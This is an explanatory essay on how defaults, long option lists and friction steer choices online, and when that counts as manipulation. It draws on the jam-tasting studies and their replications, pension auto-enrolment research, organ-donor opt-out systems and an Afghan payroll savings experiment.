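# Choice Overload, Default Effects and Friction as Means of Manipulation Online

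## Defaults, numerous options and friction, and when their use is manipulation

Every website or app that offers a choice presents the options in some order and wording, often with one already selected, and requires more work for some options than for others. Economists call this the choice architecture. It can change what people choose even when the options and their prices stay the same, and firms and governments design it with that in mind. Much of the argument about manipulation online concerns the option selected by default, the number of alternatives, and the effort each one takes.

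A checkout page for train tickets can combine a default, numerous options and friction. A pre-ticked box near the bottom adds travel insurance for £6, and a link beside it opens a list of thirty other policies. A buyer can accept the insurance by doing nothing, but one who wants no insurance must open a settings panel, untick the box, press a button to continue without cover, and confirm on another page.

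The ticked policy is the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. The default effect is the increase in an option's share of choices caused by making it the default. The list of thirty may cause choice overload, in which adding options leads to a worse outcome (no choice, a poorer choice or less satisfaction). Researchers running experiments have long disputed how often this happens. The four steps to refuse are friction, the time, effort or attention a choice requires beyond its price. Friction that keeps people from what they want is also called sludge. The company could instead have used an active choice, with two empty boxes, one for yes and one for no, and required the buyer to pick one before paying.

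Researchers report the size of such effects mainly in percentage points or as Cohen's d. A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 30% is 10 pp. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations.

Whether the ticked box is a "nudge" depends on the definition. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, meant any feature of choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) points out that, taken literally, this definition would count a 10,000-volt electric shock as a nudge. The paper prefers the wording of the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, which also rules out appreciable increases in the time, trouble or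 social sanctions attached to an option. Under this stricter wording, the ticked box can be a nudge, but the four-step refusal can't. If the page benefits the company by steering buyers into insurance they would not otherwise choose, it is a dark pattern.

### A small model of searching

A simple model shows how defaults, long lists and friction reinforce one another. Suppose a user has a default worth d on a scale from 0 to 1 (this is not Cohen's d). Examining an alternative takes effort equivalent to a loss of c on the same scale. A share q of the alternatives is relevant to the user, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rest are worth 0 to the user, who can't tell which alternatives are relevant without examining them.

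Looking at one more option helps only if that option is relevant and better than the default. The probability of this is q(1−d), and the average improvement when it happens is (1−d)/2. The expected gain is therefore q(1−d)²/2, and looking pays only if that exceeds c. Setting the two equal and solving for d gives the threshold:

d* = 1 − √(2c/q)

The user keeps any default worth at least d*. This rule is a special case of a result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) that a "reservation price" rule is optimal even when the alternatives differ from one another. In the simpler version on lecture slides from Columbia University, the searcher continues until the best item seen so far is better than the threshold. The University of Helsinki's *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) includes a discount for delay in the same condition,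 so a slow page or a waiting period also counts as friction.

With c = 0.05 and every alternative relevant (q = 1), d* is 0.68. Doubling the friction lowers it to 0.55, and so does making half the options irrelevant, because d* depends only on the ratio of c to q. Doing both lowers it to 0.37. A firm whose default is worth 0.4 to a user would therefore lose that user under the original conditions but keep them after both changes, without having improved the default.

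If the list is long enough, d* is also what a user with a poor default can expect to gain from searching, after subtracting c for each option examined. At c = 0.05 and q = 1, such a user examines about three options on average and settles on one worth about 0.84. Subtracting about 0.16 for the search leaves 0.68. Padding a list with irrelevant options lowers d*, so it hurts the people who search as well as those who give up. Length by itself does no harm here. Three hundred relevant policies are no worse than thirty, since the user stops at the first one that is good enough. In this model overload comes entirely from dilution, and a good filter can undo it by raising q.

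The user in the model also makes better decisions than most people. Someone who procrastinates may agree that searching is worthwhile and still put it off every day, so even a very small effort can keep them on a very bad default. A buyer who never notices the ticked box makes no comparison at all, so the values of c and q don't matter. Regret can make the length of the list matter, because a person who has read through twenty policies may keep thinking about the others and be less happy with the one they pick.

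People may also read the default as advice. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, suggest that employees see a default pension plan as somewhat legitimate because they suppose somebody thought about what suits most people. Friedman, in an essay of the same title, accepts that an employee who doesn't know which option is better can rationally go along with the default, but only if whoever set it was trying to fit employees' preferences. Once employees learn that the setter had some other aim, they lose that reason to trust the default, which matters a great deal when the setter is a company selling insurance.

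### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation can be broadly defined as influence that works by bypassing a person's deliberation or exploiting weaknesses in it, though this definition is hard to make precise.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats hidden influence as the essential feature of manipulation. The target is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and targeting a particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse, but neither is strictly necessary. An influence can be open even if people do not understand the psychology behind it. For example, smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet can guess roughly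 who put it there and why. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the warnings in order to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would have been hidden.

A second group of accounts defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that a strict reading of this definition covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages, and excludes guilt trips and nagging. A looser reading, which counts any non-rational influence, also includes dressing well for a job interview. Sunstein offers a compromise, calling an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that deciding how much engagement is "sufficient" requires a value judgment.

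The remaining account treats manipulation as trickery. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. The obvious example is causing a false belief, but causing unwarranted guilt or fixing someone's attention on something that hardly matters to the decision would also count.

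Suppose the insurance box comes in three versions. The disclosed box has a clear note beside it saying that the company ticked it and earns a commission on each policy. The helpful box has no note, but the policy is cheap and most buyers would want it if they thought about it. The self-serving box has no note either, and the policy is worth less to nearly every buyer than it costs.

If manipulation is hidden influence, the disclosed box is not manipulative, even if the policy is poor. Susser and colleagues defend this kind of verdict with the example of friends who parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. The drinker knows what the friends are doing, so the decision, however bad, is still the drinker's own. In their view, friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the drinker will see them, do manipulate, even though the drinker agrees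 that drinking less would be better. Good results therefore don't excuse the helpful box, but it might be excused because buyers can guess correctly why the company ticked it. They probably guess wrong about the self-serving box if they take the tick as a sign of what suits most travellers.

This relies heavily on disclosure, perhaps too heavily. Knowing about an influence is different from being able to resist it. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. A transparent nudge may also be hard to resist, since a candid note beside the box doesn't reduce the four steps needed to refuse.

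The idea of bypassing reason hardly separates the three boxes, since all three rely on the same inertia. On the strict reading, none of them is manipulative, because any buyer who notices the tick can think about it and remove it. On the loose reading, the helpful box is as manipulative as the self-serving one, and the note matters only for buyers whom it prompts to stop and think. The philosophers Hausman and Welch accept something close to this. In a passage quoted by Collins (2018) in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they argue that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces their control over their own deliberation, even when the push is for their benefit. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) likewise give the default on organ-donor forms as a possible case of beneficial manipulation, and add that one could still call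 it harmful because it overrides autonomy or deliberation.

The trickery account matches ordinary judgement most closely. The disclosed box creates no false belief, and buyers who take the helpful box as a recommendation believe something true. But a seller who knows that the policy is bad value, and counts on buyers reading the tick as advice, is passing off a bad reason as a good one. Those buyers may still be reasoning well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that nudging is compatible with reasoning well, and that this creates its own danger because designers can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

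But defining manipulation as trickery leaves out friction. A buyer who sees the four steps, decides that £6 is not worth the bother and keeps the policy has not been fooled. In the search model, this buyer simply faces a higher c. Susser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Uber's ride-hailing app, which lines up a driver's next trip before the current one ends. They write that drivers may feel pressured but nothing is hidden, so the practice is not obviously manipulative. They judge Uber's demand maps more harshly, because the maps mixed current demand with predicted demand and misled drivers about where they would earn more.

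Some philosophers count pressure short of coercion as manipulation, which would include the four steps. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) tries to unite pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake, which can include choosing against one's own better judgement. This fits the subscriber who resolves to cancel and never gets round to it, but not the buyer who correctly calculates that refusing is too much trouble. For that buyer, the better complaint may be that the company demanded pointless effort, which can be wrong whether or not it is manipulation.

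### The argument that some default is unavoidable

Somebody has to decide whether the insurance box starts ticked or empty. Thaler and Sunstein base much of their defence of steering on the fact that such decisions are unavoidable. They describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange it for the customers' good, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, but the food has to be in some order. Similarly, an employer with a pension plan must decide whether new staff join unless they object or stay out unless they apply, and staying out is not inherently the neutral arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein treat active choice, which requires people to decide for themselves, as one more design with effects of its own, and they note that many employees would prefer not to have to choose. Sunstein (2024) argues that people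 cannot wish away choice architecture in general, however committed they are to freedom.

It is hard to dispute that some influence on people's choices is unavoidable, but much less clear what follows from that. Hansen and Jespersen reply that a setting designed to influence people is morally different from one that happens to, because intention brings responsibility. Everyone must die some day, but this doesn't justify killing anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the situation to a crowded subway car, where some bumping is inevitable, but a passenger may not use that as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Hausman and Welch concede that shaping a choice must be permissible where it is unavoidable, but say that deliberate shaping still imposes one person's will on another.

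This reply shows that a default is not innocent merely because there had to be one. Thaler and Sunstein still seem right to reject arranging the cafeteria food at random. But their argument does little to justify a box set to serve the company, because it concerns planners who aim at other people's welfare. They treat a director who sets out to fatten her customers as someone nobody would defend. Their argument doesn't extend to friction either. Although the box must start in some state, nothing obliges the company to put four steps between a buyer and a refusal.

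Friction also undermines one of the tests that Thaler and Sunstein propose for choosing a default. Where planners can't measure welfare directly, they might ask what most people would choose if they had to make an explicit choice, or they might require such a choice. Failing these, they might pick the default that the fewest people leave, because those who stay are presumably satisfied enough. That inference is reasonable when leaving is easy. In the search model, though, users leave a default worth 0.4 when d* is 0.68 and all stay when d* is 0.37, so a low rate of opting out may only show that the firm made opting out difficult.

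## The jam experiment and the dispute over choice overload

The company selling train insurance could lengthen its list of rival policies, hoping that buyers will give up and keep the one already ticked. This would work only if long lists put people off choosing. The best-known evidence that they do comes from a jam tasting in a Californian grocery store.

In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams on a table in an upscale shop. Everyone who came up to the table got a coupon for $1 off any jam of the brand on display. When there were 24 jams, 60% of passers-by stopped, compared with 40% when there were 6. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

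Iyengar and Lepper found much the same with students. Of the students offered 6 essay topics, 74% handed in an essay, compared with 60% of those offered 30. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* that the essays from the shorter list were also better. In another study, students picked a chocolate from 6 or from 30. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) report in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* that the students with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among the students with 6. At the end, 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of the other group.

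The 30% and 3% are shares of the people who stopped, and the two tables may have attracted different people. Iyengar and Lepper suggested that 24 jams might have attracted curious passers-by with no interest in jam. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because about 12 of every hundred people who walked past bought jam when the table held 6, compared with about 2 when it held 24.

Other limits of the design are harder to overcome. The two tables differed in how many jams shoppers could taste, but shoppers from both had to pick their jars from the same shelf elsewhere in the shop. The six jams might also have been unusually good ones. And a shopper who leaves without exotic jam has not obviously made a mistake, so the experiment measures lost sales better than harm to shoppers.

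### Failed replications and an average near zero

The psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne (2008), in *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice*, repeated the tasting in an upscale Berlin grocery store. Over two Saturdays, he switched the display between 6 and 24 exotic jams every hour and gave coupons to 504 customers. Among those who saw 6 jams, 33% used the coupon, compared with 32% of those who saw 24. With so many customers, he had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Californian one (d = 0.77), and about a 95% chance of detecting one less than half that size.

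Scheibehenne looked for differences that might explain the result. His jars stood in neat rows, whereas Iyengar told him that hers had been rather disordered. His shop in the centre of Berlin also drew many tourists, who may enjoy a big selection more than weekly shoppers do. He therefore ran a similar study in a residential neighbourhood, offering 280 customers 3 or 12 Spanish red wines, and again found no overload. A laboratory study with jelly beans also found none, and his colleague Rainer Greifeneder failed to reproduce the chocolate result.

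The Berlin study also gave some reason to doubt how the six jams in California were chosen. Both teams had picked their small sets by asking students to rate flavours by name. In Scheibehenne's shop, the two flavours the students had rated worst were among those customers tasted and bought most. If the Californian ratings predicted customers' tastes just as poorly, the small table could have held the most popular jams by chance.

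Scheibehenne and colleagues then gathered every experiment they could find, including unpublished ones, which gave them 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The average effect was d = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12, where a positive d means that people did worse with more options. Published results were about 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, and newer experiments tended to show less overload than older ones. One would expect both patterns if journals had been more willing to accept a surprising result than the duller ones that followed it.

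An average of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that more options help in some situations and hurt in others. The results varied more than chance would produce. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated that the true effects have a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, roughly three in ten situations would have overload of at least d = 0.2, and about one in four would have a benefit from more choice of at least that size. But when they removed the six highest and six lowest results, little variation beyond chance remained, so much of the spread may come from a few extreme experiments.

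### Four conditions that could reconcile the results

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found much more support for the effect. They analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four factors that make overload more likely. After accounting for these factors, they found that a larger assortment had a significant overall effect.

One factor is the complexity of the set, meaning how the options compare in value. Choosing among thirty insurance policies is easy if one is both the cheapest and the most generous, but much harder if one has better medical cover, another covers lost luggage, and a third pays out for delays. Adding attractive options makes people more likely to put off a decision, while adding unattractive ones can make them less likely to, because the good ones then stand out.

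Chernev and colleagues separate this from the difficulty of the task, which includes time limits and the amount of information about each option. A buyer with two minutes to compare policies on nine features has a harder task than one with an evening to compare the same policies on price.

People also differ in how sure they are of what they want. Someone who always buys dark chocolate with hazelnuts can scan a shelf of sixteen bars for it and ignore the rest, and is more likely to find it there than on a shelf of four. Someone with no favourite has to work out a preference while comparing the bars.

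The remaining factor is the person's goal. Overload is more likely when people want to decide quickly and with little effort than when they are browsing for pleasure. A brochure with two hundred hotels can be fun to leaf through at leisure, but not for someone who needs a room tonight. The evidence for this factor is harder to compare with the evidence for the others, because most of the relevant experiments asked people which assortment they preferred and did not measure how they fared with one.

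Several experiments in the 2010 meta-analysis compared larger and smaller sets under both easy and hard conditions. Positive numbers again mean overload:

| Options compared | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 16 chocolates | clear favourite: d = −0.36 | no clear favourite: d = 0.72 |
| 6 or 30 pencils | one feature described: d = −0.12 | six features described: d = 0.81 |
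| 6 or 30 MP3 players | four features described: d = −0.28 | nine features described: d = 0.54 |
| 6 or 30 chocolates | no time pressure: d = 0.08 | time pressure: d = 1.21 |
| 5 or 50 coffees | familiar with coffee: d = 0.09 | unfamiliar with coffee: d = 0.64 |

These pairs show how both teams could be right. Pooling the two groups in the first row gives an effect of about 0.17, which describes neither group. Chernev and his co-authors had already argued in a 2010 comment that researchers designed many of these experiments to show the effect changing sign. The average across the literature therefore depends on how many easy and hard conditions researchers chose to run. This makes it a poor guide to how often overload happens in shops, so the zero average doesn't prove that overload is rare, and the jam result can't be taken as typical either.

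Still, the four factors are of limited use for predicting overload in advance. Many of the groups were tiny (the time-pressure result of 1.21 comes from 21 people), and small experiments with striking results are most exposed to publication bias. Scheibehenne and colleagues confirmed across studies that people with expertise or firm preferences benefit from more options, but found no set of conditions sufficient to produce overload reliably. Lack of a favourite, for instance, seems necessary, yet the Berlin shoppers, who were offered jams sold nowhere else, showed no overload.

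### Is there a best number of options?

If some choice is better than none, and too much is worse than a moderate amount, satisfaction should rise and then fall as the number of options grows, in an inverted U. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for this pattern by plotting the size of the effect against the size of the larger set. The curve they fitted explained only 2% of the variation in effect size.

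Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that this kind of test can miss the curve if its peak differs between people. They instead look at how much experiments disagree with one another. Suppose satisfaction rises by one point with each added option until the peak, then falls by one point with each option after it, and the peak is at 10 options for novices and 14 for experts. An experiment comparing 2 options with 6 finds a gain of four points for both groups, and one comparing 20 with 24 finds a loss of four points for both. But an experiment comparing 10 with 14 finds a loss of four for novices and a gain of four for experts, so disagreement is greatest around the peaks.

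Other explanations predict a different pattern. If everyone's satisfaction peaked at 12 options and people differed only in how steeply it rose and fell, experiments would agree near the peak and disagree further away. Zhang and Xu prove that, for a broad family of curves, disagreement could not be greatest in the middle if there were no peak.

Zhang and Xu applied this reasoning to the data that Chernev and colleagues had used, leaving out the experiments that asked people to choose between assortments. The standard deviation of the effects was 0.25 where the two set sizes averaged 5, rose to 1.74 where they averaged 12, and fell to about 0.5 by 15. They take this as strong evidence for an inverted U with a moving peak.

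The argument is ingenious, but it rests on fairly few experiments at each size, and researchers didn't pick set sizes at random. The chocolate experiment in the first row of the table, which split people by whether they had a favourite, compared 4 options with 16, an average of 10. If researchers who were trying to reverse the effect tended to use sets of about that size, some of the disagreement at that size would reflect their choice of design. Zhang and Xu also acknowledge that their method can't measure how far the peak moves.

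Data from a web shop suggest that the most satisfying number of options may vary widely. In a 2017 experiment that Zhang and Xu re-examined, 611 people chose from a page displaying 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50, a range that includes the 24 jams and 30 chocolates that seemed to be too many in Iyengar and Lepper's experiments. The original researchers' standard tests did not establish any overload. The experiment gives little support to a designer who would cut such a page to six chocolates because of the jam study.

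### Why more options might put people off

Comparing options takes effort, and people who expect a lot of it may not start comparing. The time-pressure and product-feature experiments fit this explanation well, as does an experiment with coffees in which a larger selection reduced satisfaction only when the researchers had not sorted it into categories. Misuraca and colleagues note that labels such as "A" and "B" helped as much as informative ones. Meaningless labels don't make coffees easier to compare, so part of the burden may come from how unmanageable the selection looks.

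A second explanation is anticipated regret. In a large set, the best rejected option is likely to be nearly as good as the chosen one, or better. People who expect to keep thinking about it may prefer not to choose. They may also worry about defending their decision. In one of Scheibehenne's charity experiments, overload appeared when participants knew that they would have to justify their choice. Regret should be worst for people who won't settle for less than the best option, but researchers who tested for this in several experiments did not find that such people suffered more from large sets.

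People may also draw conclusions from the size of the menu. A shop with only six jams has presumably chosen flavours that sell, so a customer who knows nothing about jam can pick one at random and do reasonably well. With 24 flavours, a random pick is more likely to be something odd. But people can also draw favourable conclusions from a large menu. In one series of experiments, participants thought more highly of a brand that offered finer distinctions within its range. A shopper who sees a huge selection may also reasonably conclude that good options will still be there next week. Leaving without buying would then be a sensible decision to wait, although an experimenter who watches for only one day would record it as overload.

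### Pension funds and the pull of the default

Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2004) studied the same question in retirement savings, using data on some 800,000 employees whose firms offered 401(k) plans, the main type of workplace pension in the United States. The plans offered between 2 and 59 investment funds. Participation was highest in plans with fewer than ten funds and lowest in those with 59. They estimated that participation was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds.

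That is a modest difference next to the jam result, but it involves much more money. It is also a correlation. Employers decide how many funds to offer, and those with long menus may differ from the rest in other ways that affect saving, such as the age of their staff or how well they explain the plan. Iyengar and her co-authors could adjust only for the differences they had measured. In 2009, Scheibehenne and Todd ran a randomised experiment in which 191 people chose from either 6 or 63 mutual funds, and found no effect. This makes it harder to assume that the long menus caused the low participation, although one laboratory result doesn't refute a pattern among hundreds of thousands of real savers, who face a more consequential decision and can put it off for years.

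When employees have to apply to join the pension, staying out is the default. A longer menu of options could be used to manipulate people if it made them more likely to keep the default. Under standard theories of choice, adding options may draw people away from the default but should never make anyone more likely to keep it.

In *Limited attention and status quo bias*, Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu (2017) use limited attention to partly explain the finding that status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing option, is more common in larger choice sets. A person always notices the status quo but may overlook some of the alternatives. Suppose someone has the patience to look at only five alternatives, and just one of those available is better than the status quo. If there are five alternatives, this person will always find the better one. If there are thirty and the person looks at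 five at random, they will find it only one time in six and otherwise keep the status quo.

This differs from the search model in the previous section, where a long list did no harm by itself because a user could stop at any option that was good enough. It also differs from theories of decision avoidance, in which people retreat to the status quo because choosing is unpleasant. Dean and colleagues object that avoidance alone can't explain why introducing a status quo can change which of the *other* options people choose. In their model, the status quo also rules out some alternatives that a person might otherwise have picked, so it can shift choices among those that remain.

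The two explanations suggest different tactics for a company that wants to keep people on its default. If people avoid hard decisions, the company gains by making the policies difficult to compare. If they run out of attention, it can put the one good alternative in the middle of the list, even if every policy is easy to understand.

The wider literature gives less reason to expect a strong effect. In the experiments that measured whether people chose at all, those who didn't choose received a default or nothing. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no difference between these experiments and the ones that measured satisfaction, so there is little sign that long menus push people to the default on average. But comparing short menus with long ones can understate the default's advantage. Suppose 20% of buyers leave the default when offered one rival policy, and two more policies would each suit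 a further 20% equally well. If only 35% leave when offered all three, a researcher comparing 20% with 35% will conclude that more choice helped, even though 25% of buyers stayed on the default when a policy on the list would have suited them better.

### When a designer could rely on overload

A designer can profit from overload only if the company gains from people who give up. Iyengar and Lepper's shoppers who gave up bought no jam, so the shop lost sales. The train company gains because a buyer who gives up on the list leaves the box ticked and pays £6.

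Its customers also choose under conditions close to those in which overload has appeared. Few people have a favourite travel insurer or want to spend long looking for one. The policies differ in many details, and the company could make them harder to compare by listing them all at once, in no particular order, while a timer counts down the minutes until the seat reservation expires. Leaving out familiar names would also make overload more likely. Misuraca and colleagues describe experiments with 6 or 24 mobile phones in which overload appeared only when the researchers had hidden the brands. A button to sort by price, or one policy that was plainly better than the rest, would remove much of the overload.

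Even under all these conditions, the company could not count on choice overload. The Berlin jam tasting met several of them and showed no effect. But the company has a steady stream of customers, so it can show thirty policies to half of them and five to the other half, and keep the long list if it leads more people to stay with the ticked policy. It can do this without knowing why the long list works or whether it would work elsewhere.

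A buyer who sees thirty policies is unlikely to suspect that the company listed so many to discourage looking. If it did, the list is a hidden influence in Susser and colleagues' sense, even though every policy is visible. An outsider would find this motive hard to prove, because retailers also have ordinary reasons to stock a wide range. In many of the field studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues reviewed, shops that cut their range sold less or saw no change in sales.

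## Automatic pension enrolment and the measured power of defaults

Long menus make people keep the default only in some situations. Setting the default has a much more dependable effect, and the best-known evidence for this comes from the same 401(k) pension plans.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health and insurance company that changed its pension plan on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees could join after a year of service. To join, they had to fill in a form or phone the plan's administrator, choose how much of their pay to contribute (up to 15%), and divide the money among nine funds. After the change, the company enrolled all new employees on arrival unless they refused. It put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, a very safe investment with low returns. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time. The company still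 added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of pay, but only after the first year.

Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it, who had to sign up for themselves. When each group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, compared with 37% of the others. The company had also dropped the one-year wait, but this explains little of the gap. Among employees who had to sign up, about 49% were in the plan after 15 to 27 months, whether they had waited the full year or could join sooner.

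Participation also became more equal. It had ranged from 13% to 68% across pay bands, and now ranged from 80% to 95%.

The default also seems to have led some people to save less. About 61% of the new employees contributed exactly 3% of their pay, all of it to the money market fund, a combination that only about 1% of earlier employees had chosen. Many of the 61% would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had only drawn in people who would not otherwise have joined, about 53% of new employees would have been contributing 3%. The actual figure was 65%, so the default seems to have moved the other 12% of new employees away from a different rate. Most earlier participants had chosen 6% or more.

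The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying these figures by the participation rates gives an average across all employees, including non-participants, of about 2.7% of pay before the change and 3.8% after it. Participation more than doubled, but average saving across all employees rose by only about one percentage point of pay.

Employees gradually moved away from the default rate and fund. Over the first 15 months, the share of participants who had kept both fell from 92% to 57%. Very few left the plan, and nearly everyone who opted out did so in the first month.

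### Why long-run savings rose less

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees for longer. They studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. When they projected from the first year of employment, as early research had done, the policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income. The estimate fell to 0.6% when they accounted for what happened after that year. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, it fell from 2.0% to 0.6%.

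Their measure is the constant contribution rate that would have left an employee with the same retirement savings at the end of the job, assuming a 5% annual return. Suppose someone who earns $30,000 contributes 3% for a year and then leaves with $900 in the account. At the time, employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and send the money as a cheque, unless the employee arranged to move it to another retirement account. Almost all the money in such small accounts was paid out by cheque. The employee would then have almost no retirement savings from a year in the pension, because the default payout undid the effect of automatic enrolment.

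Across all account sizes, employees who left took out 42% of their savings as cash. Many also left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. Depending on the firm, between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years.

Meanwhile, employees who had to sign up for themselves were catching up. At the firm with the highest default rate, automatic enrolment initially raised total contributions by 2.3% of income, but by the end of the first year the gap had shrunk to 0.6%. Earlier research had also suggested that about 85% of employees would accept the automatic yearly increases, but in a larger sample of 21 firms, only 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third.

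Nine firms are a small sample, and the average could differ elsewhere. When Choi and colleagues used the higher acceptance rates (about 60%) from plans run by the investment company Vanguard, the effect at the firms with yearly increases rose by 0.4% of income, but was still far below the early projections. On the other hand, their measure leaves out what people do with the rest of their money. They cite research in which higher unsecured debt offset about 20% of the extra pension saving.

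### Organ donor registers and transplants

The gap between a default and its intended result is even wider in organ donation. In an experiment published in 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Most of the difference therefore came from the opt-in form, which left out people who were willing to donate when asked.

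Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donor sign-up across countries. As Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) recount in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, the percentage of people signed up was in the high nineties in opt-out countries and far lower in opt-in countries. But the opt-out figures include everyone who has done nothing. In England, which switched to opt-out in May 2020, 40% of the population have registered a decision to donate and 4% a refusal, according to Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*. If silence counts as consent, 96% of people in England are willing donors, including the 56% who have registered no decision.

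The Netherlands also switched in 2020, but it records a decision for every adult. Of these adults, 34% have said yes, 31% have said no, and 11% leave the decision to their family. The remaining 24% did not reply and are recorded as having "no objection".

A transplant requires more than an entry in a register. According to *Assessing the influence of affective attitudes, demography and blood donor status*, most opt-out countries have a "soft" system, in which doctors need the family's permission if the person who died never recorded a decision. The default changes what doctors may presume when they approach the family, but the family learns little from it about what their relative wanted. Transplants also depend on how people die, on intensive care, and on staff who can find donors and talk to their relatives.

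*Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* reports that consent rates for organ donation in England have not risen since the law changed. Spain has a similar law but far more donors (46.7 per million people in 2022), so the law is unlikely to explain the difference. *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales* (O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) notes that England's change coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes its early effects hard to judge.

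Comparisons between countries give mixed results. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* cites systematic reviews that link opt-out to more transplants, but also a comparison by Arshad and colleagues that found no advantage. It also reports that living people donate more kidneys in opt-in countries. Opt-out may help somewhat where hospitals are well organised, but the huge differences between donor registers don't show how many extra transplants result.

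The default is more powerful in pensions than in organ donation because payroll staff act on it every month without asking anyone again, while nearly all the important decisions in organ donation come after the default. Even so, savers' later decisions undid much of the pension default's effect.

### Effort, endorsement and endowment

Jachimowicz and colleagues use a framework in which defaults work through three channels. The first is effort, since keeping the default is easier than changing it. The second is implied endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation. The third is endowment, the feeling that the default is already one's own. Giving it up can then feel like a loss, and people tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it.

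A train ticket buyer who finds travel insurance already ticked may keep it because declining takes four steps, because the tick looks like a recommendation, and because unticking the box feels like giving up protection. Automatic enrolment reverses what counts as a loss for a new employee. Joining a pension used to mean giving up take-home pay, but now opting out means giving up retirement savings.

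Madrian and Shea found evidence that employees can take a default as an endorsement. Some employees hired before April 1998 had still not joined the plan when the company began automatically enrolling new staff. They had no default fund and had to choose one when they eventually signed up. Yet they were much more likely to pick the money market fund, the default for new staff, than colleagues who had joined before the change. Inertia can't explain this, because they had no existing fund to stick with. They most plausibly took the company's choice for new staff as advice.

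### A savings experiment in Afghanistan

In most workplaces, the channels through which defaults work are hard to separate. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, designed an experiment to separate them with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan already paid its staff through their phones, and it gave 949 of them a savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set each employee's default contribution at 0% or 5% of salary, and Roshan's match at 0%, 25% or 50% of what the employee saved over six months. Employees could choose any contribution up to 10% and change it by phone, text, email or in person.

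After two paydays, the shares of employees contributing were:

| Roshan's addition | Default of 0% | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

On average, the 5% default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% employer match. The default had less effect on the amount saved when more money was at stake. It raised the average contribution by 2.4% of salary with no match but by only 0.6% with a 50% match, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

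The lottery largely ruled out endorsement as an explanation, because Roshan told employees that chance had set their default and they had no reason to treat it as the company's advice. In a later survey, 75% believed that the company's additions were random. Very few people actively chose 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the 10% maximum.

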